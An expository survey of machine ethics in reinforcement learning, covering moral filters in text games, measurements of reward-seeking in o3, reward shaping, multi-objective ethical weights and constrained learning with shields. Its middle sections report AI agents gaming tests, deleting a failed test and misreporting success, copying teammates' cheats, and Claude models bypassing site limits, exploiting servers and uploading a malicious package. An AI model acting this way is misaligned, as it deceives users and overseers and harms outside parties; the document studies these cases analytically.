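An untrained network choosing among GPT-2's suggestions behaved almost as immorally as the agent trained on the game score. Training quadrupled progress but raised immorality by only 14%, so most of the immoral behaviour did not depend on reward. The trained agent's immorality was highest in the game *Starcross*, where it averaged 10.76, but the agent finished with slightly fewer points than it started with, so harming others there brought no gain. These results are better evidence that harm doesn't affect game rewards than that the rewards teach agents to do harm. In Craftax, by contrast, killing a cow brings food, and the unconstrained agent killed in nearly every episode.

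The human figures give some reason to expect more skilful agents to do more harm in total. The experts did far less harm per point of progress than CALM, but they still did much more overall when they completed a game, because some puzzles require it.

### What an artificial conscience achieved

The learned filter in the table uses another language model, RoBERTa, which Hendrycks and colleagues had trained on moral judgements about everyday situations. It receives the proposed command as a short sentence beginning with "I" and returns a score $f(a)$ for how immoral the action $a$ is. If the score exceeds a threshold $\tau$, the agent subtracts 10 from the action's Q-value in the current context $c$:

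$$Q'(c,a) = Q(c,a) - 10 \cdot \mathbb{1}[f(a) > \tau].$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Subtracting 10 effectively bans the action. This reduced immorality by 39% with hardly any loss of progress. (The paper's text gives 64%, but its table supports 39%. The unfiltered agent's immorality score is about 64% *higher* than the filtered agent's.) Immorality fell in 22 of the 25 games, although *Starcross* and *Moonmist* account for about half of the average improvement.

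When the true labels replaced RoBERTa's judgements, immoral behaviour almost disappeared, so recognising immoral actions was the main difficulty. RoBERTa answered only 63.4% of a hard set of moral questions correctly. It also received the command without the scene, and a command to take a lamp looks innocent unless the reader knows that the lamp belongs to someone else.

Hendrycks and colleagues compared the ban with a penalty of 0.5 points for each immoral action. Even with the true labels, immorality was 1.26 with the penalty and 0.13 with the ban. A ban works from the first step, while an agent has to learn about a penalty from experience. Points from the game can also outweigh the penalty. The penalty's one advantage is that it can be based on consequences that only become visible after the action.

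Changing the moral standard changed which acts the filter prevented. A filter that estimated how pleasant a situation would be for people left more immorality overall (2.44), but it reduced the score for the most severe acts from 0.054 per episode to 0.040. A designer who cares mainly about preventing the most severe acts might prefer this filter despite its worse total.

These agents are now outdated. They earned less than 4% of the available score, so they encountered few situations in which a competent player would benefit from acting unethically.

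### Do language models learn to please the grader?

After learning from text, a modern language model goes through reinforcement learning on tasks such as programming. An automated grader scores each attempt, for example by running tests on the code. A model that does what its user intends and a model that does whatever the grader rewards will behave differently only when the grader rewards something the user didn't intend.

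In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) developed a way to measure reward-seeking. The team came from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. They define reward-seeking as how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. This differs from reward hacking, because a reward-seeker will do honest work whenever it expects honest work to score well.

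Their method changes a model's beliefs and measures what happens to its behaviour:

1. They generate thousands of artificial documents, such as news articles and company memos, describing a world in which the grader rewards one style of code and users prefer another.
2. They train one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They give both copies the same programming tasks and count how often each uses the style in question.

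Let $p$ be the rate at which the model uses the style when the grader rewards it and a second authority, such as users, prefers the opposite. Let $q$ be the rate when the two preferences are swapped. The measure is

$$\Delta = \log\frac{p}{1-p} - \log\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

Each term is the logarithm of the odds, so the measure stays sensitive when a rate is close to 0% or 100%. A positive $\Delta$ means the model favours the grader.

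The second authority was essential. In early trials with only one, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favoured a certain style and reasoned that the leadership must agree with the law. With two opposed authorities, the method correctly identified which authority each of three test models had learned to please.

Højmark and colleagues then applied it to successive versions of OpenAI's model o3, saved during a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Across 14 sets of programming tasks, later versions acted in line with the grader more on average. When the documents set two authorities other than the grader against each other, the results changed comparatively little between versions, so the later versions had not simply become more responsive to documents in general.

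Another test involved honesty rather than code style. The model had promised a supervisor something and could complete its task only by breaking the promise. A late version broke it 87% of the time after training on documents in which the grader rewarded completing the task, and 9% of the time when the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The effect of the grader's supposed preference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points over the run.

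This is fairly good evidence that reinforcement learning caused the change, because the versions come from different points in a single run. It doesn't show which tasks or rewards were responsible, and the trend was stronger on some tests than on others. It also doesn't show how the released o3 behaves, since that model had safety training too.

Højmark and colleagues found that training the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points. Cheating may also lead to more harmful conduct. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes a November 2025 paper by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, on misalignment arising from reward hacking. An experimental model trained in real coding environments later sabotaged safety tools and cooperated with malicious actors, although nobody had trained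 it to do either.

However, reinforcement learning does not always produce reward-seeking. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the pseudonymous researcher vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect.

### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

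Suppose a model makes 10,000 practice attempts, divided equally among its tasks. A trick that works in only one task has 1,000 chances to earn reward if there are ten tasks, but only ten chances if there are 1,000 tasks. Working out what the grader checks can earn reward in all 10,000 attempts in both cases, so training has many more chances to strengthen that strategy.

*Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis with a separate toy model. Even if reward-seeking reasoning is very rare at the start, enough variety in training can make it dominant. In the model, each halving of the initial probability of this reasoning multiplies the variety required by about the same factor.

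This prediction is awkward for designers because more varied training is the usual remedy when an agent learns the wrong lesson. Højmark and colleagues mention an agent that learned to run to the right when its designers wanted it to collect a coin. Moving the coin around would penalise that habit, but it would not correct a model that works out each time what the grader rewards, since such a model scores well wherever the coin is.

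The same argument also applies to better strategies that work on every task, such as carefully following instructions. Which kind of strategy an agent learns should depend partly on how often graders reward behaviour that departs from the instructions. The variety of training tasks could also help explain why o3 and Olmo gave different results, but so could the models' abilities or the amount of training they had.

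### Cheating that spreads between agents

Language models also cheat in ordinary use. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real programming sessions and found severe misreporting of success in about 2% and severe evasion of monitoring in about 2%. In one session, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert and then reported that it had converted the tests. Such false reports wrong the user, who may rely on them. We can't tell from the rates alone what in the agents' training, if anything, led to the cheating.

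*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on how cheating passes from one agent to another. They involved 20,111 agents, about 80% of them copies of one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so every correct program failed it. The instructions prohibited writing code to suit particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent that passed the faulty test was therefore both cheating and breaking an explicit rule.

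Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone, but 33% of agents in teams cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. The sentence only described how the system measured success and did not permit cheating. With it, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated, and without it, only 4 of 68 team agents did.

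Once a teammate's cheat appeared in the team's shared record as accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Vaid considers two explanations. The acceptance may work as permission, or the teammate's code may simply show the agent how to pass an otherwise impossible test. There is evidence for both:

- Adding a line which stated that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%, although the code was the same. This supports the permission explanation.
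- When an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents who then saw one still cheated, far more than the 7% who did so alone. Permission can't easily explain that.

Vaid also placed a single cheater in networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. In the first round after the cheat appeared, 11% of agents cheated, and three rounds later 30% did. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, cheating reached only 12%. In a separate experiment with small teams, 82% of agents still cheated when the warning came after the system had accepted a cheat.

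The habit of cheating did not last well. On a second problem in the same conversation, the cheating rate was 70% among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat and 32% among the others. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the rate was 39% if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if it had not. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on their second problem.

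Vaid's experiments show that seeing an accepted cheat causes agents to cheat, because he varied what the agents saw and kept the model the same. They are not evidence that reinforcement learning causes cheating, because the models' weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stayed fixed throughout, so the agents were copying what they saw during the task. Earlier training may have made them sensitive to signs of acceptance, but the experiments did not vary training.

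Models also differed a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Differences in alignment training may partly explain this, as Vaid suggests. But he tested only one Anthropic model, and he cites another experiment in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

### Actions against real systems

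The puzzles in Vaid's experiments had no outside victims, but agents with internet access can affect people who have nothing to do with their task. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes four kinds of case involving Claude. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its own web tool.

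The last of these clearly evaded a restriction but had no obvious victim. Running commands on somebody else's server or submitting a form to a real organisation can wrong other people even if it does little damage. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it had identified had minimal real-world impact, but Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. The cases show that capable models sometimes overstep limits in pursuit of a task, but on their own they can't show that reinforcement learning caused this.

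Anthropic did look for a cause in training for four more serious incidents. Its September 2026 assessment describes how Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Fifteen systems installed it, and one of them leaked credentials that the model used to enter a security company's database.

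Anthropic identified recklessness and biased reasoning in the models' behaviour. The models were willing to risk harm to finish the task, and they read the evidence in whatever way justified carrying on, for instance by insisting that the real internet was a simulation. The investigators found no single root cause for the biased reasoning. It appeared during reinforcement learning but did not become more common as training went on, which suggests that the rewards were not directly encouraging it. This does not explain where the recklessness came from. Training with more reinforcement learning environments designed to teach aligned behaviour reduced biased reasoning on a separate test.

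## Can ethics be built into the reward?

The most direct way to discourage violations is to subtract points for them. Suppose a violation gains an agent 2.5 points and costs it 10 whenever the designer's monitoring detects it. If the probability of detection is $p$, the average profit from a violation is

$$2.5 - 10p.$$

A penalty $c$ outweighs the gain $g$ from a violation, on average, only if $pc > g$, where $p$ is the probability of detection. If a violation gains the agent 2.5 points and the penalty is 10, detection must be more likely than 25%. At 20%, each violation still gains half a point on average, so an agent with a hundred opportunities has a reason to take them all.

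A simulator that records every death has $p = 1$, so any penalty above 2.5 points is enough. Most harms are harder to observe, so an agent can raise its return either by committing fewer violations or by committing them where monitoring is weak. The penalty favours whichever is easier to learn.

Delay weakens a penalty too. With a discount factor of 0.99, a 10-point penalty that arrives 100 steps after the violation is worth about 3.7 points when the agent acts, which raises the break-even detection rate from 25% to 68%. The gain from a violation also varies by situation. In a survival game, eating a cow might be worth 2.5 points to a well-fed agent but 30 to a starving one, which would otherwise die and lose all the points it could still earn in the episode. A 10-point penalty would then not deter the starving agent even if detection were certain.

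A designer could respond with an enormous penalty, but this would also punish harmless acts that the monitoring wrongly flags. If the penalty is 1,000 points and the monitoring flags one harmless act in a hundred, the agent loses an average of 10 points per harmless act. It may learn to avoid anything that resembles a violation, such as walking near cows, and so miss the saplings that grow beside them.

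### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Reward shaping means adding extra rewards to guide an agent's learning, usually because the task reward comes too rarely to be much help. One well-known form uses a potential $\Phi(s)$, a number that estimates how promising each state is. The agent receives

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

on top of the ordinary reward each time it moves from state $s$ to state $s'$. It gains points for reaching a promising state and loses them again when it leaves. Over an episode of $T$ steps, almost everything cancels:

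$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F(s_t,s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

If the potential is zero at the end of the episode, the shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount, $-\Phi(s_0)$, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) recount in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that Ng and colleagues developed this method by asking which extra rewards leave the optimal policy unchanged.

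That property is valuable when the original reward is right, but it also preserves any mistake in that reward. If killing cows was optimal before shaping, it is still optimal afterwards. Potential-based shaping could still affect an agent's conduct, because real training usually stops well short of the optimum. Extra points for holding a sapling might help an agent discover farming early, but if killing cows earns more reward, further training will tend to bring the agent back to it. To correct an unethical optimal policy, the extra reward has to change which policy is optimal.

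### Ethics shaping

Wu and Lin (2018), in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, proposed an extra reward to encourage ethical behaviour. The designer of a shopping robot would have trouble listing every decent thing it should do along the way, such as helping a lost child. Records of people doing the robot's exact job may also be scarce, but records of people's everyday lives are easier to collect. Wu and Lin assume that most human conduct is ethical whatever the person's goal, and therefore that an action which people with many different goals all avoid is probably wrong.

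Their method first estimates a human policy from counts of what people did in each state. It then compares the agent's policy with the human one, using the KL divergence $D$ between them as the size of the extra reward:

- If the agent is more likely than people to take an action, and people almost never take it, the agent receives a penalty of $c_n D$.
- If the agent is less likely than people to take an action, and people nearly always take it, the agent receives a bonus of $c_p D$ for taking it.
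- In all other cases the extra reward is zero.

The designer chooses $c_n$, $c_p$, and the thresholds for "almost never" and "nearly always". Between those thresholds, the agent is free to ignore human habits and find a better route than people use.

Wu and Lin tested this on three small tasks. In the first, a robot crosses a 10-by-10 grid to fetch milk, and 48,620 routes tie for the shortest. The room contains 16 babies, five of them crying. Entering a crying baby's square comforts it, while entering a quiet baby's square hurts it, and neither affects the task reward. With ethics shaping, the robot hurt fewer babies and comforted more than without it, and it learned the route about as quickly. It also comforted more babies than the simulated humans did, because reinforcement learning plans ahead and the humans reacted only to babies next to them.

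The other two tasks involved driving. In one, the shaped agent ran over far fewer injured cats without a noticeable rise in collisions. In the other, it picked up more elderly people with dementia who were stranded in traffic, though its driving score was slightly lower.

These results show that the extra reward can transmit a rule, but they hardly test the assumption about human conduct. Wu and Lin generated the "human" data themselves. In the milk task, they used random walks that obeyed the ethical rules 95% of the time. Real behaviour also reflects custom and convenience. People playing a survival game presumably kill cows for food, so ethics shaping based on their play could reward the agent for doing the same. It could also discourage heroic acts because they are rare.

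The method also draws strong conclusions from little data. With the confidence setting used in the experiments, if people choose one of two options twice and never choose the other, the formula gives the chosen option a probability of 99.7%. Chance choices in a small sample could therefore look like a moral rule.

### How large must the ethical weight be?

Wu and Lin tuned the size of their extra reward by experiment. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments* (Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2021) shows how to calculate a size that is certain to be enough. *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning* (Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues, 2022) extends the method and explains how to turn a moral value into rewards.

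They begin by keeping the agent's aims apart, as a vector of rewards instead of a single number:

- $R_0$ is the individual reward, which covers the task.
- $R_N$ is the normative reward, which is −1 for each norm an action breaks and 0 otherwise.
- $R_E$ is the evaluative reward, which is positive, up to 1, for praiseworthy actions and 0 for the rest.

The evaluative reward exists because some good actions go beyond duty. For example, throwing litter aside may be permissible if it hits nobody, but carrying it to a bin is better.

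Let $V_0$, $V_N$ and $V_E$ be a policy's expected returns under these three rewards. A policy is ethical if it never breaks a norm, so that $V_N = 0$, and also has the highest possible $V_E$. It is ethical-optimal if it has the highest $V_0$ among the ethical policies, which means the agent does its task as well as it can while remaining fully ethical.

Standard learning algorithms need a single reward, so the designer combines the three as

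$$R = R_0 + w\,(R_N + R_E)$$

and looks for an ethical weight $w$ that makes every optimal policy ethical-optimal. For any policy, the combined return $V_0 + w(V_N + V_E)$ is a straight line in $w$, and its slope is the policy's ethical return. The most ethical policy has the steepest line, so it overtakes all the others once $w$ is large enough. The algorithm finds that point in three steps:

1. Compute the convex hull, which consists of the policies that are best for at least one positive weight.
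2. Find the policy on the hull with the highest ethical return, and the runner-up.
3. Solve for the weight at which their lines cross. Any larger weight is sufficient.

Their example is the public civility game. Two agents walk to their destinations, and the learning agent finds rubbish blocking its path. It can push the rubbish aside quickly, which may hit the other agent, or take the time to put it in a bin. The learning agent loses 1 point per step and gains 20 on arrival. Hitting the other agent earns an ethical reward of −1, and using the bin earns +1. Three policies are on the hull:

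| Policy | Individual return | Ethical return | Best when $w$ is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unethical: pushes the rubbish aside regardless | 4.67 | −0.50 | below 5.2 |
| Regimented: obeys the norm but does no more than it must | 1.43 | 0.12 | between 5.2 and 7 |
| Ethical: always uses the bin | 0.59 | 0.24 | above 7 |

The ethical policy beats the regimented one when

$$0.59 + 0.24w > 1.43 + 0.12w,$$

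which gives $w > 7$. With a weight of 7.1, a basic learning algorithm should learn to use the bin, and in their experiment the agent did so in fewer than 1,500 episodes.

The weight of 7 has no moral meaning of its own, because it depends on the scale of the rewards and on how the agent discounts the future. In the 2021 version of the game, the ethical rewards were ten times as large and the sufficient weight was 0.7. The returns in the table are consistent with a trip of three steps for the unethical policy and five for the ethical one, and the discount factor of 0.7 greatly reduces the return from the longer trip. With a discount factor of 0.99, the same three policies would need a weight of only about 1.6. A designer who changes the task reward, the map or the discounting has to calculate the weight again.

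### What the guarantee requires

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove that, under their conditions, a large enough weight $w$ always exists. Suppose an unethical policy earns $g$ more individual return than the ethical-optimal policy and $d$ less ethical return. The ethical-optimal policy scores higher once $w > g/d$. This is the earlier penalty calculation, applied to every policy. A finite environment has finitely many policies that choose one action per state, so one of these ratios is the largest, and the designer needs a weight above it.

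The ratio can be very large. If a policy earns 2 extra points by causing 0.001 extra violations per episode, the weight has to exceed 2,000.

The proof also assumes that at least one policy is fully ethical. If an agent can reach an injured person in time only by breaking a norm, no policy both obeys every norm and earns the most praise, and the theorem doesn't apply. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues deliberately set such dilemmas aside.

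The designer needs an explicit model of the environment to compute the convex hull. This takes roughly $n \log n$ times as much computation as solving an ordinary single-reward problem, where $n$ is the number of policies on the hull. The computation is manageable for a small grid but infeasible for Craftax, where even a single view allows more combinations than any computer could list.

The guarantee covers only optimal policies, so an agent that falls short of the optimum may still violate norms, however large the weight. Simple algorithms find an optimal policy in the civility game, but the best agents in full Craftax did not even learn to eat plants.

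Finally, the mathematics can guarantee that the agent puts $R_N + R_E$ ahead of its task, but the designer still has to make sure that $R_N$ and $R_E$ reward the intended behaviour. The definition treats more evaluative reward as more praiseworthy conduct, so an agent that could repeatedly take rubbish out of the bin and put it back would count as more ethical each time.

### Rewards taken from moral theories

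Philosophers disagree about what a moral reward should contain. In *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023) wrote simple rewards based on several moral theories and compared the behaviour each one produced. They call these rewards intrinsic because each agent calculates its own reward from a moral standard instead of just adding up its points in the game. The survey *Learning Machine Morality through Experience and Interaction* (Tennant et al., 2023) classes this approach as a hybrid of top-down and bottom-up design.

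The main test was the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which two agents repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each agent always earns one more point by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The table gives four of the rewards an agent might receive for one round.

| Agent / opponent | Points for each | Selfish | Utilitarian | Equality | Kindness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
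| Cooperates / cooperates | 3, 3 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| Cooperates / defects | 1, 4 | 1 | 5 | 0.4 | 5 |
| Defects / cooperates | 4, 1 | 4 | 5 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Defects / defects | 2, 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The utilitarian reward is the sum of both agents' points. With this reward, cooperating earns one more point than defecting whatever the opponent does, which exactly reverses the selfish incentive. A deontological agent, which follows a duty, loses 5 points for defecting against an opponent that cooperated in the previous round. Another agent gives equal weight to equality and kindness.

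Each pair of agents played 10,000 rounds, and Tennant and colleagues repeated this 100 times. The utilitarian, deontological, kind and mixed agents always ended up cooperating with one another. They also cooperated with a selfish agent, which exploited them in every run. The mixed agent's concern for equality did not protect it, because its reward averages equality and kindness. Cooperating with a defector scores 0.4 for equality and 1 for kindness, an average of 0.7, while defecting averages only 0.5.

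The equality agent was harder to exploit because its reward is the same whether both agents cooperate or both defect. It always defected against the selfish agent, but two equality agents also ended up defecting against each other half the time. The equality agent also exploited the other moral agents in 15–20% of runs. With much longer training, it slowly moved towards cooperation, so some of this bad behaviour came from incomplete learning.

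The rewards therefore worked as designed, but an agent that never wrongs anyone can still fail to protect the people who depend on it. How moral agents fared against selfish ones depended on the game. In the volunteer's dilemma, where mutual defection gives the worst result, selfish agents exploited the most cooperative moral agents in about 56% of runs. In the stag hunt, where mutual cooperation gives the best result, the same moral agents reached mutual cooperation with selfish ones more than 55% of the time. A follow-up on larger mixed populations, *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents* (2024), found that some types of moral agent could steer selfish agents towards cooperation.

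### From game players to language models

*Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2024) applied similar rewards to a language model. Developers usually train such models on people's preferences between pairs of answers, which leaves the underlying values implicit. Tennant and colleagues instead wrote rewards that spell out a deontological or a utilitarian standard, and used them to fine-tune Gemma2-2b, a small open model, by reinforcement learning on the iterated prisoner's dilemma.

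The moral rewards changed how the model played. A model that had first learned a selfish strategy could also unlearn it through further training with a moral reward. When Tennant and colleagues tested the trained models on four other two-player games, some of the moral strategies carried over.

This is encouraging because the model applied what it had learned to payoffs it had not trained on. But these games are all similar, with two players who each choose between two actions. The experiment doesn't test whether a model that cooperates in them might still cheat at programming or mislead a user.

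Later projects have varied the training method and the moral content. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples instead of rewards. The examples came from an economic formula with a moral weight $\kappa$ between 0 and 1. In the standard version, an agent gives weight $1-\kappa$ to its own payoff and $\kappa$ to the payoff it would get if the other player acted as it does. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs above, such an agent cooperates when $\kappa$ exceeds 0.5. The designer can set how moral the agent should be with a single number, but choosing that number is itself a moral decision.

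In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2026) applied reinforcement learning outside games. They started from 680 morally ambiguous scenarios, added reasoning in the style of different moral frameworks, and trained models to apply a framework consistently to new scenarios. This is closer to what agents must do in an open environment, though choosing well in a described scenario is easier than acting well over thousands of steps. *A Roadmap for Human-Agent Moral Alignment* (Tennant et al., 2025) proposes combining explicit moral rewards with reward models learned from people.

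### Preferences that no reward can express

All these methods assume that some reward function captures what the designer wants. A standard reward function is Markov, meaning that it depends only on the current step. Abel and colleagues (2021) studied which tasks such a function can express. In one kind of task, the designer chooses a set of acceptable policies and wants every policy in the set to be optimal and every other policy to be worse. Abel and colleagues proved that for some environments and some sets, no Markov reward achieves this. One example is an agent that may go round a grid in either direction, as long as it always goes the same way.

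Equal treatment has the same structure. Imagine an insurer's pricing agent that meets customers from groups A and B at random and charges each a high or a low price. The designer accepts either price, provided that both groups pay the same. Let $J(HL)$ be the return from charging group A the high price and group B the low one, and so on for the other policies. If prices don't affect who arrives next, each return is just a part from group A plus a part from group B, so

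$$J(HH) + J(LL) = J(HL) + J(LH).$$

Suppose both fair policies are optimal, with return $J^*$. The left side is then $2J^*$. Neither discriminatory policy can earn more than $J^*$, so both must earn exactly $J^*$. Any reward that makes both fair policies optimal therefore makes discrimination optimal too. Even if the fair policies have different returns, they cannot each beat both discriminatory ones, because the left side of the equation would then be larger than the right.

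The designer can avoid the problem by deciding on one price in advance, or by adding a record of earlier prices to the state so that the reward can penalise a difference, though learning gets harder as the record grows. Abel and colleagues also provide an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward for a given task in a finite environment, or determines that none exists. But the algorithm needs a list of the acceptable policies as input, and nobody can write that list for an open environment.

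In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2023) apply a stricter test by asking whether a single reward can rank all policies, from best to worst, as the designer would. The full ranking matters because agents in complex environments rarely find the best policy, so the reward also has to rank imperfect policies correctly. Skalse and Abate prove that when a designer wants to combine several rewards, a single reward can reproduce the intended ranking only if that ranking comes from a weighted sum of those rewards.

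Many ethical rankings, such as lexicographic orders, are not weighted sums. In a lexicographic order, a lower aim counts only among options that tie on every higher one. Suppose sparing cows comes strictly before earning points, and the designer tries to express this with a penalty of 1,000 points per cow killed. A policy that earns 50 points and kills 0.010 cows per episode on average scores 40. One that earns 52 points and kills 0.011 scores 41, so it ranks higher although it kills more cows. A penalty of 10,000 would correct this case, but it would fail if one policy earned 2 more points than another and killed 0.0001 more cows.

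Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues calculate an ethical weight that ranks the right policy first in a finite environment. This is compatible with Skalse and Abate's result, which shows that the ranking of the other policies will still contain mistakes.

Some standards concern what an agent could do as well as what it does. Skalse and Abate give the example of requiring an agent to always be able to return to its starting state. An ethical version would be requiring it to avoid irreversible harm. Ordinary rewards typically cannot express such instructions. They also cannot express the usual forms of risk aversion, so a fixed penalty per death treats ten deaths in one of every ten episodes the same as one death in every episode.

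A weighted sum cannot express a limit on violations, for the same reason that it cannot express a lexicographic order. Suppose the designer will tolerate at most 0.1 cow deaths per episode on average. Policies that kill 0.02 and 0.08 cows are both acceptable, so only their task returns should decide between them. A policy that kills 0.2 is unacceptable however high its task return. A weighted sum applies the same penalty to each additional death on either side of the limit, so it cannot reproduce this ranking.

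## Can unethical actions be ruled out by constraints?

A designer who will tolerate at most 0.1 cow deaths per episode can't express that limit as a fixed penalty, but can state it as a constraint separate from the reward. The agent then looks for the policy with the highest task return among those that meet the limit. A constraint can also apply to single actions, in which case another program blocks a forbidden action before the agent carries it out.

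Few researchers in machine ethics have tried constrained or safe reinforcement learning. Vishwanath and colleagues list three papers in that category, compared with 13 under multi-objective methods. Engineers have more experience with constraints. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a chapter on constraints, in which the main applications are drones and computer networks.

### Limits on the average number of violations

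A constrained Markov decision process adds two things to the ordinary kind: a cost function $C(s,a)$ and a limit $d$. If the cost is 1 for each violation and 0 otherwise, a policy's expected total cost $J_C(\pi)$ is its expected number of violations per episode. With $J_R(\pi)$ as the expected task return, the problem is

$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi) \le d.$$

Many formulations, including the one in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026), discount costs as well as rewards. The limit then no longer applies to the number of violations. With a discount factor of 0.99, a violation 500 steps into an episode adds less than 0.01 to the total cost, so an agent could kill 50 cows after that point and still meet a limit of 0.5. A designer who cares equally about early and late deaths should leave the costs undiscounted. Even then, the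 limit applies only to an average, so, like a fixed penalty, it is unaffected by how the deaths are spread across episodes.

According to *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025), a paper on self-driving cars, the most common way to solve such problems is the Lagrangian method. It uses a penalty $\lambda$, called the multiplier, and adjusts it during training. The agent learns from the reward $R - \lambda C$ in the usual way. Meanwhile the algorithm measures the mean number of violations $\hat{J}_C$ and updates the multiplier with step size $\alpha$:

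$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \alpha(\hat{J}_C - d)\big).$$

Suppose the step size is 0.1, the limit is 0.5 and the agent's recent episodes contained 0.9 violations on average. The multiplier rises by

$$0.1 \times (0.9 - 0.5) = 0.04.$$

If the penalty for each violation was 2 points, it is now 2.04. If the mean later drops to 0.3, the multiplier falls by 0.02. The designer chooses how many violations to tolerate, and the algorithm searches for the penalty that keeps the agent to that limit. This search can be slow. At 0.04 per update, a multiplier that starts at zero needs 250 updates to reach 10, and the agent exceeds the limit throughout.

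At any given moment the agent is still maximising a weighted sum, which cannot express a limit, but adjusting the multiplier $\lambda$ can make its average behaviour meet one. For example, suppose one policy earns 10 points with one violation per episode, and another earns 4 points with none. Under a limit of 0.5 violations per episode, the best an agent can do is follow each policy in half of its episodes, for an average of 7 points. When $\lambda$ is slightly below 6, the agent prefers the first policy, commits one violation per episode, and the multiplier rises by 0.05. When $\lambda$ is slightly above 6, the agent prefers the second policy and the multiplier falls by 0.05. The agent keeps switching between the two, so its average over many updates meets the limit, although about half of the policies it passes through do not.

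*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* describes the method as guaranteed to converge to the optimal policy given unlimited data, because these problems have a "zero duality gap", meaning the best return under the limit equals the value of the Lagrangian formula at the best multiplier. In the example, both are 7. But the policy the agent has when training stops may still exceed the limit, so a designer has to measure that policy's violations before using it.

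Constrained policy optimisation, a method from 2017, applies the limit to each step of training. It estimates how a small change to the policy would affect return and cost, then makes the change that raises the return most while keeping the estimated cost within the limit. If the current policy already exceeds the limit, the method first reduces the cost. The estimates are reliable only for small changes, so each new policy has to stay close to the last and can still slightly exceed the limit. Ashton (2021) also notes in *What criminal and civil law tells us about Safe RL techniques* that the agent can still reach bad states while it explores, which can make learning outside a simulator expensive.

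### Blocking actions before they happen

An agent that learns from penalties has to kill some cows to find out that killing them is costly. That does not matter in a simulator, but it would on a farm. A shield can prevent even the first death, because it blocks or replaces forbidden actions before the agent carries them out. Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni, in *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, explain how engineers build one:

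1. They write the requirement in a temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always", "next" and "eventually".
2. They make a simplified model of the environment, including how others in it may behave.
3. From this model, a program computes how likely each action in each state is to lead to a violation.
4. The shield blocks the actions for which this probability is too high.

A shield can limit the agent to safe actions before it chooses, or replace unsafe choices afterwards. In both cases the protection starts with the first step of training. As Ashton notes, the shield is largely independent of the learning method, so a designer can combine it with many kinds of agent.

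How well a shield prevents unethical actions depends on the information it has. A shield against killing cows must detect cows and predict which actions will hurt them. Shields often also need to predict several steps ahead. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop. If its shield checks only the next step, the car may get within 30 metres of a pedestrian at that speed, too close to stop in time.

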